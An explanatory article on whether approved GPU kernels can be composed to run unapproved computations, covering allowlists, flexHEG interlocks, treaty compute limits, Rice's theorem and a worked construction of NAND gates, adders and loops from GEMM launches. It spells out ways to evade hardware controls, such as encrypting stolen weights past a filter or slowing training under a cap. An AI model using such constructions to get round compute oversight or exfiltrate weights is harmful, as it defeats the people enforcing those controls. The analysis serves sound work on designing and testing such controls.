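# Can approved GPU kernels be combined to run unapproved computations?

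## What a kernel allowlist checks and what it leaves free

A kernel allowlist is a security measure that lets an AI accelerator run only kernels that reviewers have examined and approved. Accelerators are the chips, mostly GPUs, that do nearly all the arithmetic in training and running AI models. A kernel is a program that runs on an accelerator, and is unrelated to the kernel of an operating system. Most kernels are small and do one thing, such as multiplying two matrices or adding two arrays of numbers.

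Companies with valuable models want a kernel allowlist to keep unapproved code off the chips where a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, sit unencrypted. People who work on AI treaties want a way to limit a data centre to the kinds of work its owner has declared. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for AI facilities that have to withstand attacks by the most capable states. It requires accelerators that handle the most sensitive models to verify a cryptographic signature on all code before executing it, including the binaries of single operations. According to the draft, current implementations have no mechanism against "composition attacks", in which an attacker combines individually authorised operations to smuggle data out.

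A chatbot's reply takes many thousands of kernel runs, and an ordinary computer beside the accelerator controls which kernels run, in what order and on what data. Kernels that reviewers approved individually may therefore perform an unapproved computation when combined.

### One matrix multiplication, from the host to the chip and back

NVIDIA's *Programming Model* gives the standard terms. The host is the CPU and the memory attached to it. The device is the GPU, and device memory is the GPU's own memory. Every application starts on the host, which copies data to device memory and launches, or starts, kernels on the device.

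Suppose a program has to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, A and B, which are in host memory. NVIDIA's *Intro to CUDA C++* describes the same steps for adding two vectors. The host first reserves a region of device memory for each of A, B and the result C, and receives the address of each region. At 16 bits per number, each region takes about 34 megabytes. The host then copies A and B to the device over the connecting bus.

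The host then launches the matrix-multiplication kernel with a command that names it, sets how many threads will run it, and passes its arguments. These are three addresses, the dimensions of the matrices, and possibly a flag for transposing one of the matrices. Arguments that control what a kernel does in this way are called control parameters. On the device, threads work in blocks, and each thread reads its position in the grid of blocks to determine its part of the job. If each block handles a square of 128 by 128 results, the launch needs 1,024 blocks. They carry out about 137 billion multiplications and additions, which a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second finishes in about a seventh of a millisecond.

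The host does not automatically wait for a launched kernel to finish, so it has to synchronise with the device before it copies C back. In a real model, the host would rarely copy C back, because device memory keeps its contents between launches and the next kernel can read C in place. Kernels compose when one writes its output to an address and the host passes that address to another as input. The ordered series of launches is the launch sequence.

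### How the check works

An allowlist check compares a kernel's machine code with a record of what the reviewers approved. In the simplest version, the record is a list of cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file of any length, and is 32 bytes long for the widely used SHA-256. Changing one bit of the file produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same hash. The checker computes each kernel's hash and blocks the kernel if the hash isn't on the list.

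In a signature scheme, the reviewer signs a kernel's fingerprint with a private key, and the checker holds only the matching public key. Reviewers can then approve new kernels without changing the checker. Withdrawing approval takes more work, because an old signature stays valid until someone revokes it.

Red Hat's *Protecting Triton kernel deployments with cryptographic signatures* (2026) describes a small test of signed kernels in Triton, a language and compiler for GPU kernels. Its engineers signed a stored kernel, ran it, and then wrote random bytes over one of its files. The next run stopped with an invalid-signature error. However, an allowlist is hard to keep complete when software compiles kernels just in time, while the application is running. Red Hat could not sign kernels during compilation, and its example configuration sends any kernel missing from the signed store to the compiler,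 which builds it unsigned.

A match shows that the file is the one the reviewers saw, but not how the host will use it.

### A deployed case: NVIDIA's vision accelerator

NVIDIA ships an allowlist for its Programmable Vision Accelerator (PVA), a low-power engine in its Jetson and DRIVE AGX computers, which go into robots and cars. The allowlist applies to executables for the PVA's vector processor, the VPU. NVIDIA markets the PVA for image-processing jobs such as feature extraction, to free the GPU for AI work.

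NVIDIA's *VPU Application Signing* describes a script that collects the signatures of compiled executables into an allowlist file, and a tool on Jetson machines that merges the files of different software packages into one system-wide list. When checking is on, any attempt to register an executable whose signature is missing from the list fails, before any work starts. NVIDIA's *group CUPVA Resource C* specifies that the call that creates an executable for registration belongs to the initialisation phase and is not available at run time.

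Since version 2007 of the driver (a version number, not a year), the check has been off at boot unless the system's builder configures it otherwise. It used to be on by default. According to an older edition of NVIDIA's Jetson guide *PVA Authentication*, only signed code runs by default; in a newer edition, users who want the protection have to enable it explicitly. A privileged user can switch the check on or off by writing a 1 or a 0 to a debugging file. Some production systems lack that file and have a read-only file system. On the safety-certified version of the car software, the list is part of the system image, so changing it means rebuilding and reinstalling the image.

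This arrangement protects an administrator against other people's code. It offers little protection against the administrator, who can turn it off or load a different list, so it is poorly suited to a data centre whose owner might be the one breaking the rules. In their paper on *SAGE*, a system for proving that GPU code ran unmodified, Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2023) explain that an attacker with full control of the host's software can control, among other things, the address of the kernel that runs and its parameters.

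### The flexHEG guarantee processor

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes flexHEG, a proposal to move control of the check from the host to separate hardware. The design seals each AI chip, or several together, in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, much simpler processor. This guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the rest of the world and can read the information and instructions going in and out. It can certify claims about how the chip was used and, if its owner or a group of states configures it to, block work that breaks a rule. An August 2024 memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, had already proposed that executable instructions pass through a "compliance processor" before the main chip could load them.

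Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, call a component in this position an interlock. They argue that software in a protected area of the host can keep a credible record of what ran, but the owner can still run other software without any record. A monitoring chip outside the data path can take readings, but an attacker may be able to feed it false ones. If the interlock is the only way into the accelerator, it can inspect and block everything that enters, and nobody has to trust the accelerator's internals. An interlock also shows how data moves between accelerators, which matters because each one alone may appear to be doing standard matrix multiplications.

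The closer the interlock is to the chip, the faster it has to be. An H100, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU, exchanges about 3 terabytes per second with its own memory, 900 gigabytes per second with neighbouring GPUs, and 128 gigabytes per second over the bus that leads to the wider network. Petrie and Aarne therefore favour replacing the network card for existing hardware. This suits rules about clusters better than a kernel allowlist, because kernel launches normally travel from host to GPU without passing through the network card. An interlock there would need another way to observe them.

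FlexHEG is a proposal, and it covers far more than allowlists. A list of approved kernels is one of the simpler rules a guarantee processor could enforce. Petrie and Aarne suggest something similar, a library of pre-defined, checkable operations. It would be used with a compute graph, in which the developer declares which operations run and which results feed into which. They expect the library to be fairly small because accelerators are specialised. They also roughly estimate that an accelerator processes ten kernels per second and that each takes a kilobyte to describe. That rate looks too low to design for, because thousands of multiplications like the one above can run one after another each second.

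### What stays free

Wherever the check takes place, the allowlist limits which kernels can run. The host still chooses the launch sequence, sets each launch's control parameters and fills the memory that the kernels read.

Even a kernel as harmless as the addition example in NVIDIA's introduction can do different things depending on its arguments. It takes the addresses of three arrays, A, B and C, and a length. For every position below that length, it writes the sum of the entries in A and B to C. If the host fills B with zeros, the kernel copies A to C. The host picks both addresses, so approving this kernel also approves a general copying program. If the host passes the same address three times, the kernel doubles every entry, and k launches in a row multiply the array by 2ᵏ. With a length of 1, it changes only one number. The kernel's code is the same in every case, so its hash matches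 every time.

Approving a second kernel lets the host compute much more. With elementwise addition and multiplication, it can evaluate any polynomial. To compute x² + 3x, it multiplies x by itself, multiplies x by an array of threes, and adds the results. Higher powers only require more launches.

The vision accelerator gives its host the same freedom. According to NVIDIA's *Host API*, the host creates the executable and a program object, configures the program's data flows, submits the program to a queue and waits. NVIDIA's *group CUPVA Program C* lists handles that let the host set values inside the executable and redirect its data pointers. The allowlist contains signatures of executables, so it doesn't check those values.

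The choice of data is the least obvious of these freedoms. If a stolen model has the same architecture as a company's approved model, the company can run both with the same kernels, in the same order and with the same shapes, changing only the weights. Data can also affect what a kernel does, because some kernels branch on the values they read or use them as memory addresses. Inputs that the designers never planned for can turn this behaviour into an unintended computer, which security researchers call a weird machine.

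The broadest possibility is that a combination of approved kernels is Turing-complete, meaning it can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. Roughly, a Turing-complete system only has to store results, choose its next step based on a stored result, and repeat steps for as long as the computation needs. Every general-purpose programming language meets these requirements. Physical chips have finite memory, so for real hardware the term means that only time and memory limit what the system can compute.

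The host is Turing-complete whichever kernels are on the list. The important questions are whether arbitrary programs can use the accelerator's speed, and whether anyone can tell in advance what a given program will do. No general method can determine whether a program on a Turing-complete system will ever stop (the halting problem), and Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial question about what a program computes. Petrie and Aarne raise both results and leave open how much they matter for accelerator workloads, which is reasonable because the answer depends on the workload. A fixed series of launches, each of which finishes, always ends, and a reviewer can follow it step by step, but the theorems apply once loops and branches depend on the data.

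### The example list

The eight kernels below are an example allowlist for testing. They are close to the minimum for running a current language model. Such a model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector, a row of thousands of numbers. GEMM (general matrix multiplication) does most of the arithmetic.

| Kernel | What it computes | What it does in a language model |
|---|---|---|
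| GEMM | αAB + βC, for matrices A, B, C and scale factors α, β | Applies the model's weights to the token vectors |
| Elementwise addition | xᵢ + yᵢ | Adds the output of each part of a layer back to its input |
| Elementwise multiplication | xᵢ · yᵢ | Lets one set of values scale another up or down, as a gate |
| SiLU activation | x / (1 + e⁻ˣ) | Supplies the curved function without which stacked matrices would collapse into one |
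| RMS normalisation | gᵢxᵢ / √(mean of x² + ε), with learned factors gᵢ and a tiny constant ε | Keeps the vectors at a steady size from layer to layer |
| Softmax attention | softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V, where d is the length of each row of Q and K | Lets each token draw on information from the tokens before it |
| Table lookup by index | Row i of a table T | Turns a token's number into its vector |
| Argmax | The position of the largest entry | Picks the highest-scoring token as the next one |

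To produce one token, the model looks up the vector of the previous token and passes it through its layers. In a common design, each layer takes twelve kernel launches. The attention half consists of normalisation, a GEMM, attention, another GEMM and an addition. The other half consists of normalisation, two GEMMs, SiLU on one of their results, a multiplication that combines the two, a last GEMM and an addition. A 32-layer model needs 384 launches for its layers, plus four for the initial lookup and the final normalisation, GEMM and argmax. The token that argmax picks becomes the index for the next lookup.

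That makes 388 launches per token, all from the list. Reviewers who wanted to approve sequences one by one would face more than 10³⁵⁰ possible sequences of 388 launches using the eight kernels, not counting the parameters the host can set. This example is simplified. Real software often merges several of these operations into one kernel, most models need a further step to encode word order, and many services choose the next token partly at random instead of by argmax.

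## Deciding what the list has to rule out

Reviewers cannot approve 10³⁵⁰ launch sequences one by one, so whoever designs an allowlist has to decide which computations it must prevent. Knowing whether the approved kernels are Turing-complete helps very little with that decision.

Every accelerator with a host is part of a Turing-complete system, if we ignore memory limits as usual. This is true even if the accelerator's allowlist is empty, because the host can run any program slowly on its own processor.

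Leaving the host out makes the question more informative, but the answer can still mislead. Approved kernels may be able to express every program, but too slowly for anyone to use them. Or they may be unable to choose the next step from a stored result, and so not be Turing-complete, but still permit what the designer wanted to stop, such as training. Training repeats a cycle: run the model on some examples, measure the error, work out how each weight contributed to it, and adjust the weights. Anyone who fixes the number of cycles in advance can write the whole run as an unrolled program, a straight series of launches with no decisions in it.

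### Three aims

A designer might want the list to stop all unapproved computation, to stop one class of computation such as training, or to stop that class only above a certain size or speed.

A company guarding its model's weights needs the strictest version, because a thief can do harm with very little computation. Suppose a filter inspects everything that leaves the chip, and the thief wants to encrypt a secret to get it past. Petrie and Aarne estimate that AES-256, a standard cipher, takes roughly 50 operations per byte. Suppose also that the chip sustains 4×10¹⁴ operations per second, but building the cipher from approved kernels is so inefficient that each useful operation takes 10¹⁰ actual ones. The chip can still do 40,000 useful operations per second, enough to encrypt a 32-byte key in 0.04 seconds. Encrypting a whole model of 405 billion parameters, at two bytes each, would take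 one chip 32 years, but 10,000 chips could do it in about 28 hours. A proof that the approved kernels can express any program should therefore worry this company at almost any speed those programs run.

Stopping all training is a little less demanding, though small jobs remain a problem. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, can take little computation. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, fine-tuning a model of 8 billion parameters on 2 billion tokens takes about 10²⁰ operations, or some 40 minutes on 100 of these chips. If the approved kernels needed ten times as many operations, the job would take about seven hours, which would hardly deter anyone. Training also needs a clear definition, because reinforcement learning, which trains a model using scores for its own outputs, spends much of its time generating text with the same kernel launches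 as a chatbot's reply.

If a rule covers only large computations, an allowlist can let through prohibited kinds of computation as long as they run too slowly to reach that size. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), for example, considers only uses of thousands of AI chips for multiple months, so that oversight need not intrude on smaller activities.

### Slowdown

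Slowdown is the number of accelerator operations that a composed program uses, divided by the number needed to run the same computation directly. If the chips stay equally busy, the running time is

time = slowdown × direct operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip).

A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take 2.5×10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days, on 10,000 chips that each sustain 4×10¹⁴ operations per second. Meta used a larger cluster, with 16,000 H100s, to train its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

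| Slowdown | Time on 10,000 chips | Chips needed to finish in 290 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 290 days | 10,000 |
| 1.5 | 434 days | 15,000 |
| 10 | 7.9 years | 100,000 |
| 10¹⁰ | 7.9 billion years | 10¹⁴ |

If the list slows an evader's training by a factor of 1.5, the evader needs only five more months, or 5,000 more chips. In that case the list has failed, whatever anyone has proved about its kernels. A slowdown this low is plausible because training consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which the example list includes.

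A tenfold slowdown is harder to judge. An evader with a fixed cluster and deadline can still train a model, but only one that needs 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁶. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the computation that goes into leading models has doubled about every six months. At that pace, a tenfold slowdown equals about 20 months of growth.

The figure of 10¹⁰ is roughly the overhead of running ordinary programs on a computer built out of a transformer, the design behind current language models. *Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) describes one such computer, which needs a full pass through a 4.7-million-parameter network for each instruction. It is general-purpose, but a training run on it would take longer than the remaining life of the Sun.

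The host processor's speed is a useful reference point between these extremes. If each chip has its own host processor running at 10¹² operations per second, the hosts alone would need about 317 years for the run. They are 400 times slower than the accelerators, so once the slowdown exceeds 400, an evader does better to use only the hosts.

Slowdown counts only operations, but running time can also grow for other reasons. Someone without a GEMM kernel could build a matrix product from elementwise multiplication and addition. The arithmetic is the same, so the slowdown is 1. But each elementwise operation on 16-bit numbers moves six bytes, because it reads two numbers from memory and writes one back. An H100's memory carries about 3 terabytes per second, enough for 5×10¹¹ such operations per second, which is 1/800 of the rate in the example. Anyone testing a list should therefore measure running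 time as well as operations.

### What governance proposals ask for

Existing law mostly bases its rules on the size of a training run. As Ansari explains, the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities". Its developer must then assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents, but the Act does not forbid such training. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers above a threshold to report to the government, until a new order revoked it in January 2025. Both the Act and the 2023 order relied on developers' own figures, and Ansari found no independent technical means of checking them in the EU, the US or the UK.

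Proposals for treaties go further and would prohibit runs above a limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how one country could verify that another's data centres are not conducting a training run above an agreed threshold. Scher and Thiergart use the threshold as a stand-in for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. They think an ideal agreement might require international approval of a safety case, but that AI safety is too poorly understood for them to work with that goal. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a hard cap, where the hardware halts a workload at 10²⁶ operations. A developer could save the half-trained model and present it as the start of a new run, so Petrie and Aarne would also hold back unexplained outside data for three months. Reaching 10²⁷ operations through ten restarts would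 then take at least 30 months.

Other proposals apply to particular kinds of work. Petrie and colleagues sketch rules that would restrict certain training techniques, cap the amount of training data, or allow large models to run only with certain safeguards. Some runs might need individual licences. They also describe how the owner of a cluster used for scientific simulations could prove that its chips did no AI work during a given month. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) lists similar uses for such hardware, including limiting dataset size and checking a model's architecture.

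Scher and Thiergart favour separating training from use indirectly, by connecting chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Text gets through a slow link easily, but gradients, the weight corrections that chips exchange during large-scale training, do not. Like a size limit, this makes the prohibited work inefficient but not impossible.

Few governance proposals need to stop all unapproved computation. The main exception is when one country tests another's model, for which Scher and Thiergart suggest a protected environment that runs only code both sides have approved. The other proposals with this requirement are about security, such as the SL5 draft.

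For a treaty that limits training runs to 10²⁶ operations, an allowlist that reliably slowed unapproved computations by a factor of 1,000 would be a great success, even if its kernels were Turing-complete. The same list would be inadequate for protecting a key. The number of operations may also be the wrong thing to limit, since, as Baker and colleagues point out, verifying that a developer obeyed a technical rule doesn't establish that the rule addresses the danger.

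### Rice's theorem

Someone also has to tell whether a given program breaks the rule. If the rule depends only on what a program computes, rather than how its code is written, and some programs break it while others don't, then by Rice's theorem no procedure can decide correctly for every program.

No checker can always tell whether a program will ever deliver a trained network. Consider a program that tries whole numbers in a polynomial equation, one combination after another, and starts training only when it finds a solution. With x² + 1 = 0, it searches forever and never trains. To be right about every such program, the checker would have to determine which polynomial equations have whole-number solutions, and a theorem completed in 1970 shows that no algorithm can do that. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (Brossard, 2026) builds a computer-checked proof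 on programs like these. Textbook proofs instead use the halting problem, with a program that first runs some other program and trains only if that one stops.

The theorem restricts reviewers less than people often think. Rice (1953) concluded in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* that there is "no effective general method", but added that special methods will exist for particular functions. For example, a reviewer can establish that the 388 kernel launches that produce one token do not train anything. A checker can also reject every program it can't analyze, though this will block some harmless ones.

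The theorem would still apply if every program were required to finish. Rice showed that it holds even when all programs are primitive recursive, which roughly means that every loop has a limit fixed before it starts. Each run then ends, but questions about everything the program could produce, over infinitely many possible inputs, remain undecidable.

Limits on both time and memory remove the obstacle in principle because, as Brossard notes, a checker can then go through all the possibilities. In practice there are far too many, since 80 gigabytes of memory can be in about 10 to the power of 190 billion different states. Even much simpler systems are hard to analyze. In *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem*, Hemaspaandra and Rothe study circuits of logic gates, which have a fixed number of inputs and always give an answer. They consider questions about how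 many of a circuit's possible inputs make it output 1, such as whether that number is even. Every such question is at least as hard as a family of problems with no known fast method, unless the question has the same answer for all circuits.

All of this applies to predicting what a program will do. A checker that looks at what has already run has a finite list of operations on known data, and Rice's theorem doesn't limit what it can work out from that list. Hemaspaandra and Rothe stress that the theorem doesn't cover a machine's actions either. For example, it is easy to decide whether a program runs for at least seven steps on a particular input by running it for seven steps. A limit of 10²⁶ operations is the same kind of rule, and enforcing it requires a trustworthy counter.

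Petrie and Aarne call the theorem's relevance to accelerator workloads "unclear". They distinguish two ways for a developer to declare a compute graph. A static declaration describes the whole computation before it starts. This works for a fixed number of steps through an ordinary network, but not for a mixture-of-experts model, which chooses which parts of the network to use based on the data. A dynamic declaration reports each operation as it happens. The theorem is not an issue in this case because the log contains only the operations performed, with no untaken branches.

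Such a log has practical drawbacks. At Petrie and Aarne's estimate of ten kernels per second and a kilobyte per kernel, the 290-day run would generate 2.5 petabytes of records, and at 5,000 launches per second it would generate 1.25 exabytes. The checker also learns of a violation only after it has begun. An hourly check would catch a long training run early, but it would come too late to stop someone encrypting a key, which takes 0.04 seconds.

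Someone also has to write a test that recognises the prohibited class in the log. Petrie and Aarne expect simple tests, such as adding up the operations behind a result, to be fairly straightforward once the log exists. They say higher-level tests still have to be developed, including one for "whether gradient descent is occurring", which would identify most training. They estimate that exploring the more sophisticated tests would take ten or more person-years.

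## Testing whether launch order alone can express any program

Even if the allowlist contains only GEMM, the host can compute any function from a fixed number of bits to a fixed number of bits. To do this, the host only needs to choose the launch sequence, the addresses and the data, without exploiting any flaw in the kernel.

### One logic gate from one matrix product

Logic gates are the basic operations on bits that make up digital circuits. AND returns 1 if both of its inputs are 1, OR returns 1 if at least one of them is, and NOT swaps 0 and 1. A set of gates is functionally complete if combinations of them can produce every possible truth table. AND and NOT together are functionally complete, but AND and OR are not, because they cannot produce NOT. When an input to NOT changes from 0 to 1, the output changes from 1 to 0, which never happens with any combination of AND and OR.

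NAND returns 0 if both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. Henry Sheffer proved in 1913 that it is functionally complete by itself. Feeding the same bit to both inputs gives NOT, and applying NOT to the output of a NAND gives AND. A reviewer who makes a NAND out of approved kernels has therefore shown that those kernels can compute every function on bits.

GEMM can compute NAND if the host chooses both operands. Let a and b be bits stored as the numbers 0 and 1. Multiplying the row [1, −a] by the column [1, b] gives 1·1 + (−a)·b = 1 − ab, which is the NAND of a and b.

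| a | b | Row times column | 1 − ab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1·1 + 0·0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1·1 + 0·1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1·1 + (−1)·0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1·1 + (−1)·1 | 0 |

The last column is the truth table of NAND. Every number involved is −1, 0 or 1, which the chip's usual floating-point formats represent exactly, so no rounding errors build up however many gates the host chains together.

The row contains −a, but an earlier gate produces a. GEMM's scale factors can supply the minus sign, because the kernel computes αAB + βC and writes the result over C. Suppose A and B are the 1 × 1 matrices a and b, and C is a memory cell that already contains a 1. With α = −1 and β = 1, a single launch replaces that 1 with 1 − ab. The host can fill an array with ones when it first copies data to the device, then use a fresh cell for each gate.

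### Nine launches for a one-bit adder

Adding two binary numbers works column by column, as in long addition. Each column takes bits a and b from the two numbers, plus a carry c from the previous column, and produces a sum bit and a new carry. Nine NANDs are enough to compute both outputs. The table shows the case where all three inputs are 1, which should give 3, or 11 in binary.

| Launch | Computes | Value when a = b = c = 1 |
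|---|---|---|
| 1 | g₁ = NAND(a, b) | 0 |
| 2 | g₂ = NAND(a, g₁) | 1 |
| 3 | g₃ = NAND(b, g₁) | 1 |
| 4 | g₄ = NAND(g₂, g₃), which is 1 if a and b differ | 0 |
| 5 | g₅ = NAND(g₄, c) | 1 |
| 6 | g₆ = NAND(g₄, g₅) | 1 |
| 7 | g₇ = NAND(c, g₅) | 0 |
| 8 | Sum = NAND(g₆, g₇) | 1 |
| 9 | Carry = NAND(g₁, g₅) | 1 |

All nine launches use the same kernel, with the same shapes and scale factors, and differ only in the three addresses. The same is true of any other circuit. Most of the program is therefore in the addresses, so "launch order" is a slightly loose description. A host that could reorder launches but not choose addresses would have much less power.

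A 32-bit addition takes 32 of these adders, or 288 launches. Some of the gates don't depend on each other, so they could share a launch using a batched GEMM, which computes several small products at once. Many libraries have one. oneAPI's *gemm_batch*, for example, can apply the formula above to a series of matrices stored at regular intervals in memory. If the list included such a kernel, the one-bit adder would need six launches instead of nine, and the 32-bit addition would need 68 instead of 288.

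Adding numbers bit by bit is useful only as a demonstration, because multiplying the row [x, 1] by the column [1, y] gives x + y in one launch. This works for whole numbers small enough for the format to store exactly (up to 2,048 in the common 16-bit format FP16). Single bits are useful for work that is awkward to do with ordinary arithmetic, such as encryption.

### Branches and unrolled programs

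Ordinary programs also branch: if a condition holds they do one thing, and otherwise another. A series of launches without decisions can imitate this by doing both and keeping one result. If c is 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't, then

result = c·x + (1 − c)·y

equals x in the first case and y in the second. This is one more GEMM, with the row [c, 1 − c] and a two-row matrix that has x above y, and it works just as well if x and y are rows of thousands of numbers. One NAND supplies 1 − c. Circuit designers call a component that does this a multiplexer. The method has a practical catch in floating-point arithmetic, where zero times infinity is not zero, so the branch that the program discards still has to produce finite numbers.

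With selection available, any program that runs for a known number of steps can be unrolled. A computer's state consists of the bits that record its memory and its position in the program, and a fixed circuit can compute the next state from the current one. To run T steps, the host writes out that circuit T times, with each copy reading the previous copy's output.

The size of an unrolled program depends on the machine it imitates. Theorists usually start from the Turing machine, an idealised computer with a tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. *Simple circuit simulations of classical and quantum Turing machines* (2021) describes the unrolled version as a brick wall. Each brick is a small circuit that handles two neighbouring tape cells, and alternate rows are offset by half a brick so that information can spread sideways. Simulating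 T steps takes 2T rows of T + 1 bricks, or about 2T² bricks.

Most of those bricks do nothing useful, because the head is somewhere else. Pippenger and Fischer showed in 1979 that circuits of size O(T log T) suffice, meaning that the number of gates grows no faster than a constant times T log T. Majumdar (2026), in *Pushdown Reachability Requires $N^2$ Time on Multitape Turing Machines*, sets out a version of the construction step by step:

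1. To simulate n steps, start with a window of 8n cells around the head. The head moves at most one cell per step, so it cannot leave the window.
2. Find out which part of the window contains the head, and use selection to cut out the 4n cells around it.
3. Simulate n/2 steps on the smaller window, and put the result back into the larger one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the other n/2 steps.

Each half-length simulation splits in the same way until only single steps remain. Each level of splitting adds a number of gates proportional to T, and there are about log₂ T levels, so the total grows as T log₂ T. For a million steps, T log₂ T is about 20 million, compared with 2 trillion bricks for the wall, though a fair comparison must also include the constant factors.

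These circuits are also so regular that a program with very little working memory can write them out, according to *Improved Bounds on the Space Complexity of Circuit Evaluation* (2025). Majumdar's proof depends on an even stronger property, that a tiny program can compute the names of a gate's inputs from the gate's own name. The host can therefore generate millions of launches with a short loop as it runs, instead of storing them in advance. The sequence is the same for every input of a given length, so someone reading a log of kernels and addresses would learn nothing about the data beyond its length.

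Unlike Turing machines, real computers can jump to any memory address at any time, which takes a lot of computation to simulate. Heath (2023), in *Parallel RAM from Cyclic Circuits*, explains that the first circuit for simulating such machines, from 1984, scans all of memory at every step. Heath finds it hard to imagine a correct circuit without cycles that avoids this, and reduces the computation only by letting wires loop back on themselves, but an unrolled program has no such loops.

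GEMM does this kind of scanning well, though. Multiplying a row that has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere by a matrix that holds the memory returns the row of memory at the position of the 1. On an H100, which reads about 3 terabytes per second, scanning one megabyte takes about 0.3 microseconds, less time than starting a kernel. Scanning all 80 gigabytes would take 27 milliseconds for every access. Unrolling is therefore practical for programs with a small memory but too slow for most programs with a large one, unless another approved kernel can fetch data by address.

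### Where loops come from

An unrolled program always ends after the number of steps its author chose, so it isn't Turing-complete. Turing completeness requires repeating the launches until the computation finishes, which the host can do with almost no work. It launches the sequence for one step, copies back a single stop bit, and launches the sequence again if the bit is 0.

The host doesn't have to check the stop bit, d, after every step. Each step can set the state to d·(old state) + (1 − d)·(next state), which leaves it unchanged once the computation has finished and d is 1. A host that checks every 1,000 steps runs at most 999 unnecessary steps.

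Denying the host a stop bit would be difficult, because a chatbot's host also needs one to stop launching kernels when argmax picks the token that marks the end of the reply. In both cases, a checker would see the same pattern of a repeated sequence and a small read-back.

Loops can also run on the accelerator. CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming its GPUs, lets the host record a series of launches as a graph and replay it with one command. NVIDIA's *Dynamic Control Flow in CUDA Graphs with Conditional Nodes* describes graphs that contain WHILE, IF and SWITCH nodes, which repeat or choose launches without returning control to the host. A kernel sets the value that controls these nodes by calling cudaGraphSetConditional. None of the eight operations on the example list needs to call it. Reviewers should look for that call in each kernel they approve, because a kernel that sets the condition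 from data in memory would let the accelerator run loops of any length while the host does nothing.

### When every composition stays linear

With some lists of approved kernels, launch order alone cannot express every program. Suppose the list contains only GEMM and elementwise addition, and one operand of every GEMM has to be a fixed matrix from an approved set. Each launch then multiplies the data by a constant matrix or adds two results. Multiplying by W₁ and then by W₂ is the same as multiplying once by W₂W₁. However many kernels the host launches, the output is still a linear function of the data, plus a constant if the host includes constants among its inputs.

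For two bits, such a function has the form f(a, b) = k + ua + vb, where k, u and v are fixed numbers. It follows that

f(0, 0) + f(1, 1) = f(0, 1) + f(1, 0),

because both sides equal 2k + u + v. NAND would make the left side 1 + 0 and the right side 1 + 1, so no choice of approved matrices and no number of launches can produce it. Spreading each bit over a whole vector doesn't help, because the same equation holds for every entry of the output. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, and rounding on a real chip gives a determined evader something to work with.

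The guarantee is also easy to lose by accident. GEMM's scale factor α multiplies the product, so it must also be fixed, or at least independent of the data. NVIDIA's cuBLAS library can read α from device memory. If the host sets the α pointer to the address of a and supplies b as the data, the kernel multiplies a by b, which makes NAND possible again. The host can also multiply two data values if it can overwrite an approved matrix with the output of an earlier launch. It can even break linearity by reading back a + b and comparing it with 2, but this requires a round trip for every gate, and the host could just as easily compute the gate on its own processor.

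The other kernels on the list matter most. Reviewers can test any kernel f by feeding it two bits and combining the four outputs:

D = f(0, 0) − f(0, 1) − f(1, 0) + f(1, 1)

If D is not zero, and the host can also add, scale and supply constants, the host can recover the product of the bits:

ab = [f(a, b) − f(0, 0) − a·(f(1, 0) − f(0, 0)) − b·(f(0, 1) − f(0, 0))] ÷ D

One more step then gives 1 − ab. Elementwise multiplication has D = 1. The SiLU activation takes only one input, but the host can give it the sum a + b. For sums of 0, 1 and 2, the outputs are 0, about 0.731 and about 1.762, so D is about 0.30. The resulting gate isn't perfectly accurate, so a long program would occasionally have to correct its bits.

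A single nonzero value proves that a kernel is nonlinear. A value of zero is weaker evidence of linearity, because a kernel may behave linearly on these inputs and not on others. Language models need a nonlinear function such as SiLU, so any list that can run a language model will fail this test. Fixing the weights in GEMM may still be worthwhile for other reasons, but it cannot keep the example list linear.

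### Graphics hardware as a parallel computer

Graphics programmers composed fixed operations into programs before most GPUs could run any code from their users. At the time, software typically controlled a graphics chip through OpenGL, a standard interface with a fixed set of drawing operations and many settings. Peercy, Olano and colleagues treated OpenGL as a parallel computer in *Interactive multi-pass programmable shading* (2000). Each rendering pass, in which the hardware draws or copies an object's pixels once, served as one instruction that acted on all those pixels at the same time. Their compiler translated shaders, small programs that calculate how a surface looks, into a series of passes.

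| What a program needs | What OpenGL offered | Counterpart with approved kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Blending new pixels with those already in the frame buffer | GEMM, elementwise addition and multiplication |
| Functions such as sine or 1/x | Lookup tables | Table lookup, or a circuit of gates |
| Storage | Copying the frame buffer into a texture, a stored image | Device memory |
| Branches | An alpha test that compares values, and a stencil that masks pixels | Selection, c·x + (1 − c)·y |
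| A test for ending a loop | A function that reports the smallest and largest values in an image | The stop bit |

As with selection, the hardware had to run both sides of any branch whose condition varied between pixels. A loop ran until every pixel had finished.

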